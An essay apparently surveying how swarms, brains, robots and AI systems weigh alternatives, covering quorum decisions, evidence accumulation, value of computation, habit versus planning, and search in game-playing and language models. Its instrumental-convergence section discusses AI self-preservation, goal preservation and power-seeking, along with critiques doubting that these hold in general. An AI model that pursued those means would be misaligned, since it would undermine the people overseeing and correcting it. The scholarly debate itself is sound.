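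A scout that finds a possible site returns and performs a waggle dance, which conveys the site's direction and distance. The better the site seems to the scout, the more intensely it dances and the more other scouts it attracts. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective* reviews evidence that most bees never visit any site, and that most of those that do visit only one. Yet swarms consistently agree on the best site. Few scouts have seen two sites, so the comparison takes place between groups of dancers.

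Scouts also work against rival sites. When a scout committed to one site meets a bee dancing for another, it may give the dancer a stop signal, and a bee that receives several of these becomes uncommitted again. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes the contest as ending when the number of bees committed to one site reaches a quorum. This stopping rule doesn't require any bee to know how many supporters the other sites have.

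*Temnothorax* ants use a threshold differently. When a colony needs a new nest, scouts slowly lead other ants to a site one at a time, and wait longer before recruiting to a poor one. If every ant at a site recruits one more every 10 minutes for a good site and every 20 minutes for a poor one, then a good site that starts with one scout has 64 ants after an hour, while a poor one has 8. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* explains that once the number of scouts at a site passes a threshold, they start carrying nestmates there, which is faster. The threshold speeds up the leading site's growth, so the colony commits gradually over a few hours.

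### Breaking a tie

A swarm could waste a lot of time if two sites were equally good. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* gives a model of how stop signals prevent this. If x_i is the proportion of scouts committed to site i and x_u the proportion uncommitted, then

`dx_i/dt = γ_i x_u − α_i x_i + ρ_i x_u x_i − Σ_(j≠i) σ_j x_i x_j`

The four terms describe scouts that discover the site for themselves, scouts that lose interest in it, scouts recruited by dancers, and scouts that give up on the site after receiving stop signals from rivals. The rates γ, α, ρ and σ can all depend on a site's quality.

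For two identical sites, subtracting one equation from the other shows how a small lead changes:

`d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (ρx_u − α)(x₁ − x₂)`

The stop signals cancel out, because each pair of rivals is as likely to remove a supporter from one site as from the other. They still matter because they increase the number of uncommitted scouts. Suppose γ is 0.16, α is 0.2 and ρ is 0.6 per hour. A lead then grows only if more than a third of the scouts are uncommitted. Without stop signals, the scouts settle with 40 per cent at each site and 20 per cent uncommitted, so any chance lead shrinks and the tie persists. With stop signals and σ at 1.68, a tie leaves 25 per cent at each site and 50 per cent uncommitted, so a site that gets slightly ahead recruits faster than it loses supporters, and its lead grows.

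Bees also use stop signals when foraging, but for a different purpose. A forager that has been in a fight at a food source, or has found it getting worse, directs the signals at bees dancing for that source. According to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, one signal causes a brief pause and seldom ends a dance, but many together reduce recruitment. In foraging, the signalling bee has tried the candidate and found a problem with it, whereas in nest choice it may know nothing about the site it opposes.

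### Thresholds in the brain

Psychologists and neuroscientists often explain quick decisions, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting, with a model in which the brain accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. In a simple version, each piece of evidence has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the right answer and otherwise favours the wrong one. The brain decides once one answer is ahead by a fixed number of pieces.

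| Lead required | Correct decisions | Average pieces of evidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 |
| 10 | 98% | 48 |

A higher threshold makes the decision more accurate but slower, so the best setting depends on how harmful mistakes and delays would be. The rule is also efficient because it settles clear cases sooner than doubtful ones. A system that instead took 19 pieces of evidence every time and went with the majority would be right only 81 per cent of the time.

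The rule's main weakness is ties. If the evidence favours both answers equally, reaching a lead of 10 takes 100 pieces of evidence on average, twice as many as in the table, and the result is no better than chance. Choosing between two excellent options also takes as long as choosing between two terrible ones, because only the difference between them counts. Lowering the threshold over time would limit the delay.

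In another version of the model, each answer has its own total, and the first to reach a fixed number wins. With the same evidence, a race to 10 is right 81 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a majority of 19, but it can stop as soon as one side has 10. A quorum works like this race because it depends on the number of scouts at one site. Stop signals make a quorum more like the lead rule, because support for one site then reduces support for the others.

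### How far the likeness goes

*A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* notes that researchers have found very similar patterns of interaction among neurons in brain circuits and among animals in groups. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* extends the comparison by treating the swarm as a single organism. It examines how a model swarm responds to sites of different quality, much as a psychologist might test a person's response to lights of different brightness. In both the swarm and the accumulation model, support for rival options builds up through many small contributions, and reaching a threshold triggers action. The decision can be sensible even if no single bee or neuron has compared the options.

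Unlike the simple accumulation model, which starts with a fixed set of answers, a swarm has to find its candidate sites, and scouts discover them while the contest is under way. The percentages in the table also assume that each piece of evidence is independent, but 20 scouts at a site don't provide 20 independent judgements if earlier dancers sent most of them there. A few overenthusiastic scouts could therefore mislead a swarm more easily than the table suggests.

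Similar equations can describe quite different mechanisms, so interfering with the parts would test the likeness between swarms and brains better than comparing their equations. If stop signals break ties by freeing scouts to change sides, blocking the signals should make a swarm take longer to choose between two identical sites. If the brain resolves close decisions in the same way, weakening the inhibition between competing groups of neurons should make those decisions take longer too.

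## Repeated and nested deliberation

Most actions lead to further decisions, by the same system or by others. A honeybee swarm chooses its new home once, for example, but the colony then has to decide every day where to forage. An earlier decision can limit later ones a lot or a little, and a system with a long-term goal has reason to take their outcomes into account.

### What an action leaves behind

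Sourbut classifies actions by how many further rounds of deliberation they lead to and which systems run those rounds. Some actions end the system that takes them. For example, a worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin. Natural selection can favour this only because it benefits the colony, which carries many of the same genes.

After other actions, the system can repeat the procedure. A parliament voting on a bill has at least two candidates, passing it and rejecting it, and after the vote it can turn to the next bill. The next debate starts from a different state, because the law has changed and some members may have changed their minds.

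A bacterium that divides makes a copy of itself, so two cells can now run the procedure, but the line can still die out. If each cell has a 60 per cent chance of dividing and otherwise dies, it leaves 1.2 cells on average, yet its line has a two-in-three chance of dying out. Sourbut adds that copying usually needs intermediaries, such as the proteins that copy genes.

An action can also delegate work to a different kind of system. When a parliament tells a ministry to carry out a law, the ministry then weighs options of its own. A robot's planner can send a target angle to a motor, which reaches the angle by reactive control, as a thermostat reaches a temperature.

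Copying is not essential for gradual improvement. Arthur points out that long-lived clonal organisms adapt without populations or reproduction, and treats reproduction as only one way that selection can accumulate.

### Decisions within decisions

Walking involves several levels of delegation. The animal in the den intends to reach the feeding ground, so it compares routes. Once it has chosen the ridge, the route determines roughly where its feet can go, and it picks each foothold as it gets there. Reflexes and circuits in the spinal cord then control the muscles. These circuits can produce walking movements without the brain, as cats with a severed spinal cord show when their hind legs are placed on a treadmill.

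Nesting greatly reduces the number of comparisons. Suppose each of the three routes takes 1,000 steps, with five possible footholds at every step. There are 3 × 5^1,000 complete sequences of footholds, but an animal that first compares the three routes, and then the five footholds at each step, makes only 5,003 evaluations. Because it chooses the route without examining the footholds, it may find that the ridge has no safe way past the summit and have to compare routes again.

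Many robots since the 1990s have combined a planner with reactive routines in a similar way, often in three layers. The top layer may take seconds or minutes to plan a sequence of tasks using a map. The middle layer chooses a routine for the current task and checks whether it is working. The bottom layer connects sensors to motors and responds many times a second. If a delivery robot meets a person in a corridor, the bottom layer steers round them without waiting for the planner. If it meets a locked door, the middle layer tries another routine, such as waiting for someone to open it, and calls the planner only if that fails. The reactive layers resemble Brooks's, but his robots had no planner.

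In both of these examples, a slower and more elaborate process directs faster and simpler ones. But a crude search can also produce a more sophisticated one. Natural selection is blind and slow, yet it produced animals that can compare routes in seconds. It controls those animals much less than an animal controls its feet, because it cannot intervene in particular decisions and affects them only through the brain an animal inherits. The two searches can therefore favour different things. Natural selection favours variants that leave more offspring, while the animal may compare routes by food and danger. An inherited taste for sugar helps an animal when sugar is scarce and can harm it when sugar is plentiful. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same kind of mismatch when a training algorithm produces a network that performs its own search.

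### How firmly a plan should bind later rounds

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), an influential philosophical account of commitment, Michael Bratman argues that forming an intention closes deliberation about what to do and turns a person's attention to how to do it. Someone who has decided to visit Rome stops asking whether to go and starts comparing flights. Fairly stable decisions help people because they have limited time for reasoning and need to coordinate with one another.

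Some engineered controllers are far less bound by their plans. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model to plan a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. If it plans five seconds ahead and replans every tenth of a second, it carries out 2 per cent of each plan. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an idealised agent that is even less bound, since at each choice it ranks the situations open to it without regard to its past choices.

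Frequent replanning lets a system respond to surprises and stops errors from building up. But it takes computation, and it can make the system switch back and forth between options. If an animal scores two equally good routes ten times, with fresh random errors each time, it will change its preference 4.5 times on average. One remedy is to switch only when the other route scores higher by some margin. Progress also makes switching less likely, because an animal near the top of the ridge has little climbing left, so a fresh comparison will usually favour carrying on.

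Replanning can leave an agent worse off even if it has unlimited time to think. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes Sia, an agent who wants only paperclips. She first chooses whether to pay 90 paperclips, and later whether to pay 1. The day before, a predictor who is never wrong gave her 100 paperclips if they foresaw that she would make the later payment. If she doesn't pay the 90, she learns the prediction before her second choice.

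Gallow supposes that Sia picks whichever option she would be most glad to learn she had picked. Once she knows the prediction, she would rather keep the last paperclip, because paying it would tell her nothing new. A Sia who reconsiders at every step can foresee this, so she expects to have received nothing if she learns the prediction. She therefore pays 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, then makes the second payment too, and ends up with 9. Philosophers call this sophisticated choice. A resolute Sia, who sticks to the best overall plan, pays only 1 and ends up with 99. A sophisticated agent could do as well if it could bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast.

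A 2026 conference abstract, *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, criticises Bratman using ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions, and cites people's choices in tasks like the two-step task as evidence that they do this. If people plan in order to decide, an intention cannot come before planning. The simulation also includes the actions that lead to each outcome, so people would select means and ends together. Deciding to get a drink and deciding how to move one's arm could be parts of one simulation at different levels of detail.

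This disagreement is partly about the word "planning". Both accounts would fit a person who simulated several holidays, settled on Rome, and only then worked out the flights. The experiments concern how people reach a decision, so they reveal little about whether people reconsider it afterwards. A more direct test would slightly improve an alternative after a participant had chosen a goal but before they reached it. A participant who replanned at every step would switch, while one who had formed an intention and stopped deliberating would often keep the original goal.

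### Instrumental convergence in terms of rounds

A system can also improve its prospects by making sure that later rounds happen and go well. This is the basis of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals favour some of the same means. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in work on artificial intelligence. Bostrom's list of such means consists of self-preservation, keeping one's goals, improving one's thinking, better technology and more resources. Sourbut restates the argument in terms of rounds:

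1. A single round has limited ability and incomplete knowledge.
2. The system has a goal that it cannot reliably achieve in one round, or that it could achieve more fully with later refinements.
3. *Other things equal*, it will then do better if its action leads to later rounds run by systems with a similar goal.
4. *Other things equal*, it will do better still if those later systems are more capable, because they propose better candidates, evaluate them more accurately, consider more of them or act more effectively.

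A system can bring about rounds of deliberation directed at similar goals by surviving with the same goal, making copies or delegating. Memory, learning, extra computation and resources can make those rounds more capable. Sourbut leaves open whether a given system could discover or use these means.

Suppose a robot has ten rounds to collect stones and can collect one in each. If it spends the first round making a better shovel, it can collect two in each of the other nine, for a total of 18 instead of 10. With two rounds, making the shovel doesn't change the total, and with one round it leaves the robot with no stones. The "other things equal" clauses also set aside costs and risks. If the robot instead spends the first round building a successor that collects two stones a round but might pursue a different goal and collect none, this raises the expected total only if the chance of that is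 below 44 per cent. Sourbut acknowledges in a footnote that reliable delegation may be fundamentally difficult.

An agent may not pursue a means even if it would be useful. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind first would keep them waiting. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

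### Agents with random desires

To find out what an agent called Sia would choose, Gallow assumes that nobody knows what she wants and draws her desires at random. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies her. The numbers are independent of one another, have the same mean, and are equally likely to lie above or below it. Sia then picks the option with the highest expected value.

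For any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, if the values of the outcomes also follow the same normal distribution. Averaging over many possible outcomes pulls an option's expected value towards the middle, so it is less likely to be the best or the worst. If two options each have one certain outcome and a third has ten equally likely outcomes, the third is best about 26 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 37 per cent.

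Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. The first day's prize is the best of the ten only 10 per cent of the time, so she waits the other 90 per cent. For a similar reason, Sia will often keep her present desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. If the three possible results have independent values from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times in three.

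These results support part of Sourbut's argument, since the bias towards later choices is close to his claim that further rounds are useful. But this bias differs from a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, get the same choice again. With random desires she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to many more choices. This is a counterexample to the claim that most goals favour self-preservation, but it is compatible with Sourbut's version, because the safe option doesn't give Sia another round.

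The bias towards keeping desires is relevant to Sourbut's condition that later rounds have a similar goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, since an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it still has. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing to prevent one. Sourbut's claim does not depend on who is right about rationality, because pressing the button leads to a better result as judged by the goal Marian has on the first day.

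### Does greater capability help with most goals?

Gallow finds no general bias towards better thinking, technology or resources. Sia might even leave more to chance by improving her mind, because she wouldn't know what she would choose afterwards. A commenter on a draft of Gallow's paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes an agent with a million time steps ahead of it and expects that most random desires would lead it to gain technology or resources early on. Gallow replies that such a start may open up more plans but also make them less predictable, and that he has no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter then removes both biases from the example by making every outcome certain and keeping the number of actions the same, and argues that comparing pairs of complete plans misses the point. Most of the *best* plans could begin by improving technology, even if any one plan that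 begins that way is no more likely to be best than any one plan that doesn't.

A simpler case suggests that the answer depends on how desires vary between similar outcomes. Suppose a robot on a straight track has ten rounds, and can stay put or move one metre left or right in each. It can also spend the first round fitting a faster gear, after which every move covers ten metres. It can finish in 21 positions with the slow gear and 19 with the fast gear. If the value of each position is an independent random number, the best position can be reached only with the slow gear 49 per cent of the time, only with the fast gear 43 per cent of the time, and with either gear in the remaining cases. But if the robot wants to finish as close as possible to a random point within 90 metres, the fast gear is better about 83 per cent of the time.

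Under Gallow's independence assumption, the number of reachable outcomes matters more than the distance between them. Other commenters on the draft object that similar worlds would normally have similar value to an agent. That objection is persuasive for goals such as reaching a place or collecting stones, and it makes Sourbut's claim about capability more plausible than Gallow's results alone suggest.

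Tarsney gives a precise meaning to "other things equal". If one situation lets an agent bring about everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly meets this condition, because a living agent could do nothing and get much the same result as a dead one. Free information meets it too, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and then the result may not apply.

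Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can settle all such cases without some knowledge of the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first kind, which guarantees success, because the second would give it only a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second kind, which raises its chance of success from the third it would have with the first kind to a half. Near-absolute power would suit both agents, so Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining such power.

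Thorstad argues that predictions of catastrophe from AI depend on agents that would seek such power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, and that showing that power is useful, or that agents have some tendency to pursue it, does not establish that they would go this far. Sourbut's argument does not establish it either, because it assumes that other things are equal, and they are not equal for a system that also values what it would destroy.

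## When comparing alternatives is worth its cost

Another round of deliberation takes time and energy that the system could have used to act, so it is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to improve the choice. In a familiar situation that rarely changes, a stored response usually works as well as deliberation and takes much less time and energy.

### The value of a computation

Suppose the animal in its den usually takes a route worth 10. A landslide has altered another route, which is now equally likely to be worth 14 or 2. The altered route is worth 8 on average, so without checking, the animal should take its usual route. If it can check first, it will switch half the time and get 14, and otherwise get 10, for an average of 12. That is 2 more than it would get without checking, so checking is worthwhile only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 2.

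The value of a computation is this expected improvement in the choice minus the cost of thinking. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson applied the theory of the value of information to computations and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. They write the value of a whole policy for thinking as

`E[max_i μ_i − c × N]`

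where μ_i is the estimated worth of option i when the system stops thinking, N is the number of computations it has done, and c is the cost of each.

A computation that cannot change the choice has no benefit. If the altered route were worth 9 or 7, its average would still be 8, but the animal would take its usual route whatever it found out. Checking is also less useful when it is unreliable. If the animal checks with a world model that is right 80 per cent of the time, a favourable prediction raises the altered route's expected value only to 11.6, and the benefit of checking falls from 2 to 0.8. If the model is right two thirds of the time or less, checking has no benefit, even if it takes no time or effort.

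Comparing alternatives is less worthwhile under time pressure. An animal that could find half a unit of food a minute loses 2 units by thinking for four minutes, which cancels the benefit of a perfect check.

Knowing the altered route's value helps more when the animal can use the answer repeatedly. If the animal will make 100 trips and the route's value doesn't change, knowing that value from the start improves the total by 200 on average. But the animal could also learn it by taking the altered route once. It would then average 8 on the first trip and 12 on each of the others, only 4 less in total than if it had known from the start. Thinking first therefore gains at most 4, unless a bad route could injure the animal. After either method, the animal can store the answer and stop comparing, but if the landslide shifts every night, the stored answer is useless by the next morning.

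### Knowing when to stop

A system that calculated the exact value of every possible computation would spend all its time doing so. A common shortcut is to estimate whether one more computation would improve the choice enough to justify doing it, assuming the system must act straight afterwards. This can make the system stop too early. Suppose the altered route is worth 16 if both a bridge and a pass are open and 0 otherwise, and each is open half the time. Checking the bridge alone cannot change the choice, because even with the bridge open the altered route is worth 8 on average, which is less than the original route. A system using the shortcut therefore never starts checking. But checking the bridge, and then the pass if the bridge is open, is worthwhile whenever each check reduces the final value by less than 1.

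The shortcut can still work well in practice. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that its assumption does not hold in general, yet their program for the board game Othello soundly beat an alpha-beta search that used the same formula to evaluate positions. Their program also examined significantly fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues give an example in which a system should sometimes use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. A program has to choose between a move that wins half its games and one whose win rate is equally likely to be a third or two thirds. It can simulate the uncertain move, but each simulation lowers its final score by, say, 0.008 of a win. The best policy is to continue until simulated wins and losses differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. About 2 per cent of the time, however,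 wins and losses are level after ten simulations. The program has then lost 0.08 of a win, almost all that perfect information was worth at the start, but it should continue because it faces exactly the same problem as when it began.

Hay and colleagues also criticise UCT, the rule that many programs use to guide Monte Carlo tree search. UCT comes from the theory of slot machines, where trying a bad machine loses money. Simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT examines moves with low averages too rarely. It also has no rule for when to stop searching and play. Their rules, based on the value of a computation, did better in one-off choices and in Go.

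### Habit or planning?

A brain that can use both stored values and look-ahead needs a way to choose between them. Daw and colleagues proposed that both systems estimate the value of each action, and that the more certain estimate determines the choice. Their simulations reproduced the finding that rats lose sensitivity to devaluation after long training but keep it when they learn two actions for two foods. In the second case, experience is spread over more actions, so each stored value remains less certain.

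The evidence is weaker for the simulations' other result, that rats keep using look-ahead for the food tray after lever pressing has become a habit. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues used, devaluation had a significant effect on visits to the tray only when the control rats were pooled with two groups of rats with brain lesions. Other lesion studies support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to one set of brain areas stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats with damage to another set lose that sensitivity even after moderate training. But the theory was built to explain results like these, so they support it less than a successful new prediction would.

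Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a rule closer to the value of a computation. The animal deliberates about an action if

`VPI > R × τ`

VPI is the value of perfect information about that action, calculated from the stored values and their uncertainty. R is the average reward the animal has been getting per second, and τ is how long deliberation takes.

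Suppose a rat has a stored value of 5 for each of two levers, and the first value has a standard deviation of 1. Learning the first lever's exact value would be worth about 0.4 units. If the second lever's value were 3, the same information would be worth less than 0.01 units, because the first lever is very unlikely to be the worse one. A rat that earns 0.1 units a second and needs one second to think should deliberate in the first case but not in the second. If it earns 1 unit a second, it should rely on habit in both cases.

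In simulations of the lever task, deliberation stopped after almost 100 rewarded trials. The simulated rat therefore adjusted its behaviour when the reward was devalued after 40 trials, but did not adjust immediately when it was devalued after 240. The rule for when to deliberate also fits some human reaction times. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error how to respond to two symbols, and the correct responses later switched without warning. People took longer to start responding while they were working out the correct responses than when they were applying what they had learned, although the movement took the same time. The fit is poorer for choices among many options. Unpractised people slow down in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, whereas the simulations slowed down in proportion to the number itself.

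Keramati and colleagues compared their predictions for extensively trained animals with those of Daw and colleagues and those of an older account by Dickinson. In Dickinson's account, behaviour becomes habitual when the animal no longer experiences a connection between how often it acts and how much reward it gets.

| Actions available | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
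| One | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two, same food | Habit | Either | Planning |
| Two, different foods of equal value | Planning | Planning | Planning |
| Two, different foods of very different value | Habit | Planning | Habit |

Experiments supported the predictions in the first and third rows, where all the theories agree. Keramati and colleagues knew of no tests of the predictions in the other two rows, which would distinguish between the theories.

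Each theory has a weakness that the other avoids. In Daw and colleagues' theory, the planner has to finish its estimate before the brain can compare it with the habit system's. Habits would then save no time, yet rats pause less at junctions as a route becomes familiar. Keramati and colleagues' rule saves time but assumes that planning gives perfect information, so an animal new to a task would stop to deliberate even if its world model contained nothing useful.

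The change from planning to habit may also be gradual. In the model proposed in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, an experienced agent searches a shallower tree instead of switching planning off. *Hierarchical Action Control* proposes that the two kinds of control collaborate rather than compete, as they might when someone decides to go home and then drives there without thinking about the turns. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* that it is still unclear how the two interact when people have to act quickly.

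### Storing the results of search

A system can also deliberate now so that it can react later. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, calls the two ways of producing a response direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out the best action for each new situation s:

`a*(s) = argmax_a U(s, a)`

where U is the value of taking action a in that situation. An amortised optimiser instead uses many solved examples to adjust the parameters φ of a function f, so that f's output is close to the solution in each example:

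`φ* = argmin_φ Σ_s loss(f_φ(s), a*(s))`

An amortised system responds to a new situation by calculating a learned function f once. It is called amortised because the computation used to produce f is spread over many later uses. If each search takes 10 seconds, solving a million training examples takes 10 million seconds. If f then gives nearly as good an answer in a hundredth of a second, it saves that much time over about a million further decisions, not counting the time spent training it.

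With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best action, while an amortised one finds the best prediction that its examples support. Millidge argues that an amortised system will therefore be unreliable in situations unlike those it was trained on, whereas a chess program that searches can in principle play arbitrarily well from the rules alone. But direct optimisation struggles when there are many possible actions, events are partly random, or the system cannot observe everything relevant. Millidge is highly uncertain, but he thinks advanced AI will probably combine the two methods and rely mostly on amortisation, as he believes people do.

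Sourbut welcomed the distinction and noted that he had described a similar one between deliberation and reaction. The two distinctions classify some cases differently. Millidge counts a system that learns a stored value for each action as amortised, but it deliberates in Sourbut's sense if it compares those values before acting. Conversely, a program that improves a single plan by gradient descent in each new situation optimises directly, but each step is a reaction.

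In his comment on the essay, Sourbut suggests that planning is practical when the options differ enough to be worth comparing and have a suitable timescale. A robot planning a journey would have too much to compute if it planned every muscle movement, and would miss obstacles if it planned only by the hour. Millidge adds that planning is easier if the system can recognise a bad branch without following it to the end, as it often can in chess. He knows of no good model of how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between direct and amortised optimisation.

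### Board games with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, trained its neural network on the results of its own searches, using games it played against itself and no human games. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, guided by the network. Training then adjusted the network to predict how often the search had visited each move and who won the game.

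For example, if the network gives two moves equal probability and the search visits them 1,200 and 400 times, the network is then trained to give them 75 and 25 per cent. The next search starts from better suggestions and can reach better conclusions, which become new targets. Although the network is amortised, its training examples improve as it does, so it is not limited to what human players already know.

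*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the network without search. A gap of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144.

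Later work showed how well a program could play chess using stored responses. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games, using evaluations from Stockfish, a chess program that searches. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but about 2,300 against other programs. People have little time to search in fast games, so the first figure probably overstates the network's strength.

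The network needed no explicit search during play, but its training depended on an enormous amount of search by Stockfish. It still compared alternatives during play by scoring every legal move with learned estimates and choosing the highest-scoring one.

### Language models that learn when to plan

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or use a tool such as a web browser. Training often makes this reasoning longer without making the answers reliably better. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, SR²AM, to decide at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue with an existing one or act without planning. A plan describes the current situation, one or more proposed actions and the situations the model expects them to produce. The language model writes these predictions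 itself, so it serves as its own world model.

To train the larger, 30-billion-parameter version of SR²AM, the researchers collected reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. Another model marked where planning was needed and wrote the plans in the required form. The researchers trained SR²AM on 10,787 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. They compared it with other systems on 11 sets of questions in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research.

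| System | Parameters | Correct at first attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| SR²AM, smaller version | 8 billion | 57.0% |
| SR²AM, larger version | 30 billion | 71.3% |
| MiroThinker-v1.5 | 30 billion | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools | 685 billion | 73.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with tools | 1 trillion | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 without tools | not given | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | not given | 78.3% |

The larger SR²AM averaged 5,518 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) per question, about half of MiroThinker's 11,295. It used 26 to 95 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than the strong systems of similar size.

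It is less clear how much of this comes from regulating the planning. The researchers retrained the model without particular components and tested it on 330 questions, three times each. Before reinforcement learning, the full version scored 66.6 per cent. A version forced to plan at every turn scored 65.2 per cent and used an average of 5,451 tokens, up from 4,925. Replacing the predicted situations with unstructured text also gave 65.2 per cent. Differences this small could be due to chance. Training on DeepSeek's original reasoning gave 65.3 per cent with only 3,844 tokens, so at this stage the added plans lengthened the reasoning. Removing the ordinary free-form reasoning lowered the score far more, to 46.8 per cent.

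The case for regulation is stronger in reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, the smaller SR²AM scored 56.2 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for an ordinary model built on the same base, and used 34 per cent fewer tokens. The ordinary model's score had peaked at step 200, then fallen. But SR²AM also started with extra training on examples from a stronger model. In a separate test, training on structured examples gave scores 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher than training on unstructured ones from the same teacher, but that test covered only the stage before reinforcement learning.

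Reinforcement learning also made the larger model plan further ahead. The average length of its plans rose by 22.8 per cent, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2 percentage points. The share of turns with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3 to 14.9 per cent, but about 70 per cent of turns still had a plan of only one step.

### Is longer reasoning a comparison?

In theory, SR²AM's planner proposes several sequences of actions, predicts their results and selects the best, but in practice the model writes one plan in a single pass. It may predict the plan's results without comparing the plan with another, so the plan alone does not count as deliberation in Sourbut's sense. The model may still compare alternatives in its free-form reasoning, which could partly explain why removing that reasoning did so much harm.

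Sourbut thinks meaningful deliberation probably needs some kind of repeated processing, and regards written reasoning as an obvious example. A language model can use writing to propose an option, return to it and weigh it against another. But it can also write thousands of tokens to work through one long calculation, while a single sentence is enough to compare two train fares. Longer reasoning therefore counts as comparing candidates only when the model generates at least two and its evaluation of them affects what it does.

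A system can compare candidates more explicitly by generating several complete answers and choosing among them. After reinforcement learning, the larger SR²AM answered 72.8 per cent of the 330 questions correctly at the first attempt, and 82.4 per cent correctly in at least one of three attempts. Generating three answers takes about three times the computation, and would gain 9.6 percentage points if the model could always recognise a correct answer, but nothing if it chose among the three at random.

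## How to tell a deliberating system from a reactive one

If a program generates three answers and chooses one, its code shows how it compares them. A trained neural network or an animal has no code like this to read, and its behaviour is weak evidence of deliberation, because a reactive system with enough stored responses can act exactly like a deliberating one. Researchers therefore combine behavioural tests with experiments on the system's internals. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that learned to play a box-pushing puzzle.

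### A table that copies a deliberator

Suppose an observer records which route an animal takes from its den on 1,000 mornings, along with everything about each morning that could affect the choice. A table with 1,000 rows can reproduce every choice without comparing routes, so it is behaviourally equivalent to the animal on those mornings. If the two differ on the next morning, the observer can add a row. So no finite set of such observations can prove that a system deliberates.

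Observing a system's behaviour can show that it is probably not using a lookup table. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. An 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets has about 2.4 × 10¹³ possible positions, even without inner walls. Training a network on 250 million moves covers at most one in 97,000 of them. If the network then solves most new puzzles, it cannot be looking up positions it has seen before. But it could be using a compact set of reactive rules, as Chapman's block-stacking program did in the dispute over universal plans.

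### Does the definition exclude anything?

One problem with Sourbut's scheme is that it applies even to a rock, which can be described as always having a single candidate action. He answers that the scheme is useful because it distinguishes systems with one candidate from those with several, and because it raises questions about reactions, such as where a reaction came from and what deliberation it approximates.

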